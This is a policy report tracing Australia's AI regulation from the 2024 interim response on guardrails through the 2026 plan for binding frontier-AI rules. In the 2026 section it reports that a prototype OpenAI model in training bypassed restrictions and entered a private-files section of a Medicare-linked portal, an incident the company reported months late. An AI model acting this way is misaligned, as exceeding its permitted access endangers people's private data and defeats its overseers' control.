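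Some press coverage also presented mandatory rules as already decided. Before the interim response was released, Brookes wrote in InnovationAus of a "commitment to mandatory regulation" (*Law reform for high-risk AI on the way*). ABC News stated in a photo caption that the government "will legislate mandatory rules" (Evans 2024, *Risky AI tools to operate under mandatory safeguards*). iTnews correctly reported that the government was considering them (*Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*).

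Some commentators praised Australia for a light-touch approach to AI regulation, which they said would give it an edge over the EU. Federation University's *Is a light touch regulation of AI in Australia feasible?* argued that much of this praise misread the response, because the government had left open how guardrails would deal with high-risk AI.

Some reporters overstated the commitment, which was partly understandable given Husic's remarks at the press conference. He referred to "the mandatory guardrails that will be announced this year" and told companies there would be "red lines that you cannot cross". His media release that day was closer to the interim response, describing the government as "now considering" mandatory guardrails.

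Husic wanted the work to happen in 2024 but refused to set a deadline. When a journalist asked which month legislation might appear, he said he did not want to tie the expert group's hands. Information Age's *Australia's plan to embrace safe AI* reported him as saying that the mandatory code would be in place by the end of the year, but the transcript does not support this.

The interim response also left open whether the government would amend existing laws or introduce a single AI Act. Days before the release, Husic had suggested that the government favoured amending existing laws, according to Information Age's *Husic teases govt's responsible AI strategy*.

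### Frontier models and the Bletchley Declaration

The government treated frontier models separately from high-risk settings. It found that the current framework did not sufficiently address the risks of either, but for frontier or general-purpose models it undertook only to recognise "the need to consider specific obligations" and to keep working with other countries on safety mechanisms and testing. The formal action on guardrails covers organisations that develop or deploy AI "in high-risk settings" and does not mention frontier models. A general-purpose model has no setting until someone uses it, so guardrails drafted on those terms might not apply to its developer.

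International work was meant to fill much of this gap. In November 2023, Husic and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, represented Australia at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, where Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. Husic said in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* that Australia would share expertise with the UK's new AI Safety Institute, which was to evaluate leading companies' models. Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist, would join the panel overseeing an annual report on the state of the science. Governments and companies had also recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks.

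The declaration set no policy goals, as Sabra Lane pointed out to Husic on ABC radio. He answered that the meeting was a "seismic shift" because governments were usually reluctant to regulate technology that crosses borders.

Two months later, the government listed "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" among the dangers Australia would help the world address. Safety advocates had complained that the discussion paper left out such risks, and this was the acknowledgement they had asked for. But the phrase appears under the principle of being a trusted international partner, and no domestic measure accompanies it.

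The government had a practical reason to cooperate internationally, because the models that concerned it were being developed overseas. But it acknowledged that developers can build those models into Australian applications, and it still had to decide what requirements those applications should meet.

### How Husic presented the policy

When Husic launched the discussion paper in June 2023, he called the safe use of AI "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with". In that release he first described benefits, such as new antibiotics and fraud prevention, and then asked for safeguards. After the Bletchley summit he wanted safety built in from the start, "not a bolt-on feature down the track". In his January release he presented the policy as a response to public demand, saying Australians wanted "stronger guardrails" on riskier AI.

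The government kept making the economic case for AI even as its tone changed. At the January press conference, Husic cited a prediction that AI and automation could add up to $600 billion a year to Australia's GDP by 2030, and called low trust a "handbrake" on adoption. He pointed to medicines and airlines as proof that strict rules and innovation can coexist. The examples support his point, but they also show how modest the government's list of measures was. Regulators can keep an unsafe medicine off the market, and apart from possible certification, nothing on the list was nearly as strong.

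Husic's stated concerns did not closely match the policy either. In January, he was most worried about disinformation and wanted people to know when AI had made what they were seeing. The policy's remedy was voluntary labelling. A journalist pointed out that people could choose models without watermarks, and Husic accepted that the rules might have to become mandatory.

Smith (2024) reported in the Australian Financial Review article *The AI Horrors Husic Will Head Off with 'Guardrails'* that Husic named other concerns in February, including the misuse of biometric data, social scoring and sophisticated criminal use of AI. Biometric Update's *Australia* (2024) quoted him as worrying about AI that "seeks to manipulate actions with a violent or criminal intent" and as saying that the days of "let it rip" innovation had gone, a line he had already used at the January press conference.

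Guardrails could govern how a police force or a shop uses facial recognition, but they would do little about criminals, who by definition operate outside "legitimate" settings. The EU already planned to ban social scoring, while the Australian response took no position on bans. When asked about bans in January, Husic said he was keeping "a very open mind" and would wait for the expert group's advice.

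### Reactions

Most of the organisations that commented welcomed the response, though for different reasons. The Australian Academy of Science, in *Australian Government's interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024), approved of the promise to avoid disproportionate burdens on research and the plan to stay involved in international governance. It still wanted a national strategy for AI in science and public investment in high-performance computing, so that Australia would not depend on other countries' computers.

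The Human Technology Institute called the response an "important milestone" because the government had accepted that existing laws were inadequate. But in *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, it noted that the government had not yet outlined any substantive change to law or policy. The institute wanted prompt reform, consultation that reached beyond experts and business, and an AI Commissioner to advise regulators independently.

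Kate Pounder, chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, told iTnews that clarity about the government's approach would help businesses plan and invest. But King & Wood Mallesons found the response "light on detail" and listed questions it left open, including which systems the guardrails would cover, whether the duties would fall on developers or deployers, and whether there would be exceptions.

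Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who had contributed to several submissions, welcomed the response but thought it "a little light and a little late". In *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?*, he doubted that voluntary guidelines could protect elections in a year when more than half the world's democracies would vote. He also criticised Australia's low public investment in AI. By his figures, it was a twentieth of the UK's, though Australia's economy was about a third the size, so Australia invested roughly a seventh as much relative to its economy.

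The government had cited $75.7 million for AI in the 2023–24 Budget, and none of this money was new in January 2024. About $41 million was the funding for business adoption and the National AI Centre that Husic had announced with the discussion paper, and the rest continued existing graduate programmes.

David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, was harsher. In *Albanese Government's Wasted Year on AI, Still No Timetable For Action*, he called the response a "vanilla booklet" and said it did nothing to stop AI companies from taking Australian content without payment. He was right that there was no timetable for action. His claim that Britain had left Australia behind is weaker, since Britain was also relying mainly on principles for existing regulators.

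Niusha Shafiabady, an associate professor of computational intelligence at Charles Sturt University, objected that the government was relying on industry's good faith, whereas the US executive order of October 2023 specified what the administration would do. She wanted compulsory watermarks and enforcement. In Cyber Daily's *Industry responds to government's AI consultation interim response* (2024), she also complained that the government had left out long-term threats altogether. This overlooks the interim response's passage on risks to humanity, although the threats she described concerned jobs and education.

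Other critics questioned the focus on high-risk settings. The Conversation's *Australia plans to regulate high-risk AI. Here's how to do that successfully* gives the example of knitting needles, which are harmless at home but may count as dangerous at airport security. Risk depends on circumstances, so a fixed list of tools or places will miss some risks. The article recommends a permanent advisory body that could also give guidance on everyday AI, and suggests borrowing from research ethics, where a committee weighs likely harms and benefits before a study begins.

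There was also a reasonable case for further consultation. The Australian Computer Society argued that regulation needed expert advice to capture AI's benefits and reduce the risks of misuse. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering urged speed in *Safe and Responsible AI report welcome but action can start today* (2024), but wanted consumer advocates involved in setting risk thresholds. The government warned that a poor definition could lead to overregulation of safe systems and underregulation of dangerous ones. Waiting also had some value because Australia imports much of its AI, and the EU had agreed on its AI Act only in December and had yet to adopt it formally.

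These are good reasons to consult on the definition of high risk and the form of the law, but weaker reasons to reopen whether high-risk AI needs binding rules at all. The government had already found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm, and it reported that submitters broadly agreed voluntary commitments were not enough. It could have committed to mandatory guardrails in January and consulted only on whom they should cover and what they should require.

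## What became of the commitments, 2024 to 2026

Within eight months of the interim response, the government had published a voluntary standard and opened a consultation on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It then set the mandatory guardrails aside and relied on existing laws. In November 2026 it announced binding rules, this time for companies that build frontier models. It plans to legislate them in early 2027.

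### The expert group, the standard and labelling

The temporary expert group first met in February 2024 and advised the department on options for mandatory guardrails. The department drew on that advice in its September 2024 proposals paper, so the government kept this promise. The department also wrote there that the government had acted on all four immediate actions from January. This was only loosely true, because the government's guidance on labelling did not appear until December 2025.

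The government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024, the same day as the proposals paper, according to Chambers and Partners. The Tech Council of Australia told its members that the standard drew mainly on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and on the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. This fits the government's promise to combine existing frameworks into one guide.

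The standard has ten guardrails, nine of which match the mandatory ones the department proposed that day. The department told businesses that adopting the standard early would prepare them for future regulation. That argument became much weaker once the mandatory version stalled. In October 2025 the National AI Centre published a simpler successor, the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, with six essential practices.

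The government issued voluntary guidance on labelling and watermarking, as it had proposed. *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' December 2025 National AI Plan, describes the National AI Centre's guide *Being clear about AI-generated content*. The guide advises businesses on visible labels, watermarks embedded in content, and file metadata. It can help honest businesses, but it does little about disinformation, Husic's main worry in January 2024. In 2024 the government introduced a bill that would have required election material altered with AI to carry a statement saying so. In March 2026 the government was still waiting for a parliamentary inquiry before considering changes to electoral law.

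### The 2024 proposals for mandatory guardrails

The proposals paper opened the consultation that the government had promised in January. Comments closed on 4 October 2024, after four weeks, and the department received more than 300 submissions. The paper went further than the interim response, calling the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The department observed that Australia had few rules on how organisations develop AI, although it had rules on how they develop gene and nuclear technologies.

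To decide whether a use of AI was high-risk, an organisation would consider possible harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

It would then weigh how severe and extensive the harm could be.

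These principles replaced the 2023 test of whether an impact was "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", which did not clearly cover brief but severe harms. Under the new principles, a bank whose fraud filter froze a tenant's account on rent day would have to consider how badly the tenant could suffer, even if it lifted the freeze the next morning. Because the principles covered effects on groups as well as individuals, they also applied more clearly to the harm done when forty employers use the same biased hiring software. They still left much of the judgement to the organisation.

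The department proposed a separate definition for general-purpose models that would bring them under the guardrails whatever their eventual use. In doing so, it answered the question it had left open in 2023. The change would also have closed the gap in the January 2024 commitment.

The ten proposed guardrails would have required developers and deployers to:

1. publish an accountability process and assign responsibility for compliance
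2. identify and reduce risks
3. secure their systems and manage the quality and origin of data
4. test models and systems, and monitor them after release
5. make human control or intervention possible
6. tell people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content
7. give affected people a way to challenge outcomes
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
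10. undergo assessments to show that they comply

The proposed mandatory guardrails again included human oversight, which was missing from the January 2024 list of possible duties. The voluntary standard has the same first nine guardrails, but its tenth asks organisations to consult the people their systems affect, while the tenth mandatory guardrail would require proof of compliance.

The department proposed three options for making the guardrails legally binding. The first was to add them to existing laws one field at a time, so a retailer using hiring software would face them only after Parliament had amended a law that covers hiring. The second was to pass a framework law that defined high risk and the guardrails once, and amend other laws so that existing regulators could apply them. The third was to pass an AI Act for the whole economy, which would bind the retailer directly. The first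 option would disrupt existing regulation least but would be the most likely to leave gaps.

### How the government set the guardrails aside

In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended the third route, a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the economy. The government had not legislated by the May 2025 federal election, after which Husic lost his place in the ministry and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews had identified where existing laws fell short. It wanted AI-specific rules only where existing frameworks could not deal with a harm and a technology-neutral rule would not work.

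The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 followed much the same reasoning. It made established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and left each regulator responsible for harms in its own field. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported that Labor had rejected the standalone AI legislation Husic had pushed for. Husic's position had hardened since January 2024, when he suggested that the government favoured amending existing laws.

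Official documents only partly explain the change. The department argued that relying on existing laws is flexible, uses regulators' expertise and lets the government target particular harms. But its safety chapter does not mention the ten guardrails or explain what had changed since the department judged the regulatory system unfit fifteen months earlier. In its March response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) grouped its answers under seven themes and did not accept or reject the recommendations individually.

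The plan matches the commission's advice, which suggests that the advice influenced it. It is less clear how much Husic's departure mattered. He was the minister most closely associated with the guardrails, but the government did not decide to legislate in the seven months between the end of the consultation and his exit. The law firm Lander & Rogers described the overall shift as a move from mandatory guardrails to a "light-touch, pro-productivity approach".

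### The case for existing laws, and the case against

Regulators already know their industries. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for example, oversees AI in medical devices and has reviewed its rules for medical software. A narrow amendment can also pass faster than a general AI Act. In August 2024 the government amended the Criminal Code to make clear that offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover deepfakes. Some suspected gaps also turned out to be small. A Treasury review found that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods and services, with only minor points to clarify.

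But the approach depends on the government keeping those laws up to date, and its record on the reforms it listed in January 2024 is mixed.

| Area | What happened |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Parliament passed a first round of reforms in 2024. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must explain how organisations use personal information in substantially automated decisions. In July 2026 a second round was still a matter for consultation. |
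| Online safety | The government committed to a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies take steps to prevent online harms. Parliament was debating the bill in November 2026. |
| Misinformation | The government withdrew its bill in November 2024 because it lacked support in the Senate. |
| Copyright | The government ruled out an exception that would let AI developers mine text and data freely. It was still consulting on licensing and enforcement in March 2026. |
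| Automated decisions by government | The Attorney-General's Department was still developing a legal framework in March 2026, following the royal commission on Robodebt. |

The 2022 review of the Privacy Act proposed a right to ask how an organisation had made a substantially automated decision. Four years later the government was still considering it. The new duty on privacy policies is weaker, because an organisation must disclose that it automates certain kinds of decision but does not have to explain a particular decision to the person it affected.

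Existing laws also tend to apply after harm has occurred, as the government had concluded in January 2024. A rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim, but only after learning that software ranked the applications and finding evidence of bias. The government's main new institution, the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and advises ministers and regulators, but does not fill that gap. Ayres and Charlton announced it in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* in November 2025. It has $29.8 million over four years, and the March response specifies that it "will not be a regulator".

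The Productivity Commission was right that the government should identify gaps in existing law before making new rules. This approach works well where a review can quickly lead to a fix, as with deepfakes. It works less well for hiring software, because clarifying each existing law separately would still leave no regulator to check the product before employers use it.

### The turn of 2026

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took charge of AI policy. In *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), a speech at the University of Sydney, he promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his own department. Middleton's *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026) reported that he was intervening in a dispute within Labor between those who wanted to minimise regulation and offer legal exemptions to attract frontier companies and those who wanted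 tight restrictions. The headline of SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) quoted the phrase "doomed to failure" from someone inside Labor.

At that point the standards were mostly about infrastructure and copyright. Large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full connection costs and minimise their water use, and artists would control whether AI companies could train on their work. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page lists both "unlocking" AI training in Australia and designing the rules among the office's tasks. Albanese said he did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because that could drive investment away.

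Five days later, ministers published a separate list of AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026) lists them as the digital duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing (setting prices using data about the individual buyer), and rules for automated decisions by government. The government had already promised several of these in January 2024.

The policy changed again after an incident involving OpenAI. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model still in training tried to access a health statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the model bypassed restrictions and entered a section holding private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. The agent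 did not compromise personal data. Albanese called the direct implications minor but said a similar breach elsewhere could be more serious.

In October a parliamentary committee on AI sent Albanese early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

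On 10 November Albanese announced that the coming standards would include binding safety rules for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists three main duties for companies: allowing independent evaluation of their models, maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment, and notifying the government rapidly of incidents. A new regulator would enforce them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. This would expand the institute's role.

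### How the new plan differs from January 2024

| | January 2024 interim response | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Duties | Possible duties on testing, transparency and accountability | Independent evaluation, security controls and rapid incident reports |
| Enforcement | Undecided | New regulator with "significant penalties" |
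| Legal status | Promise to consult on whether and how to legislate | Promise to legislate, with a bill planned for early 2027 |

The two policies have almost opposite targets. By November 2026 the government promised to bind the frontier companies it had once left largely to international cooperation, while leaving most high-risk uses to existing law. A retailer's hiring software would probably fall outside the new regime even if it ran on a frontier model, because the announced duties apply to the model's developer. An evaluation that finds the model safe from hacking or misuse would not show whether the retailer's software ranks applicants fairly.

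The new plan is much stronger on the dangers that safety advocates raised in 2023. It would apply during development, before anyone has chosen a use for the model, which is when the June incident happened. It also addresses the delay that followed, when OpenAI took months to report the breach. Albanese called Australia "a first mover", but the EU's AI Act already places safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

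Australia's leverage over overseas companies is uncertain. Albanese argued in July that AI companies need Australia's land and energy, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. But Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, pointed out in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) that a company can leave a small market if the rules cost too much. She thought the digital duty of care, with fines of up to $109.2 million, might serve as a benchmark for penalties. The largest AI companies could absorb a fine of that size, whereas EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

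The government has not set the penalties or defined which companies count as "frontier". The definition matters as much as the penalties, because a narrow one could leave out a smaller developer with a dangerous model. The Australian Computer Society asked what skills the people testing the models would need, and where the government would find people with those skills.

Criminal liability is less certain than some coverage implied. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review it commissioned after the breach, but the relevant one is only that agencies "consider options" for reforming criminal law. One option is an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that their models then cause. Such an offence could help prosecutors, who may struggle to prove that anyone at a company intended what an AI agent did. Albanese did not directly answer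 when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* shows that the union movement supported the announcement. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (24 November 2026) reported that the parliamentary committee had delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations for the government to consider before it introduces its bill.
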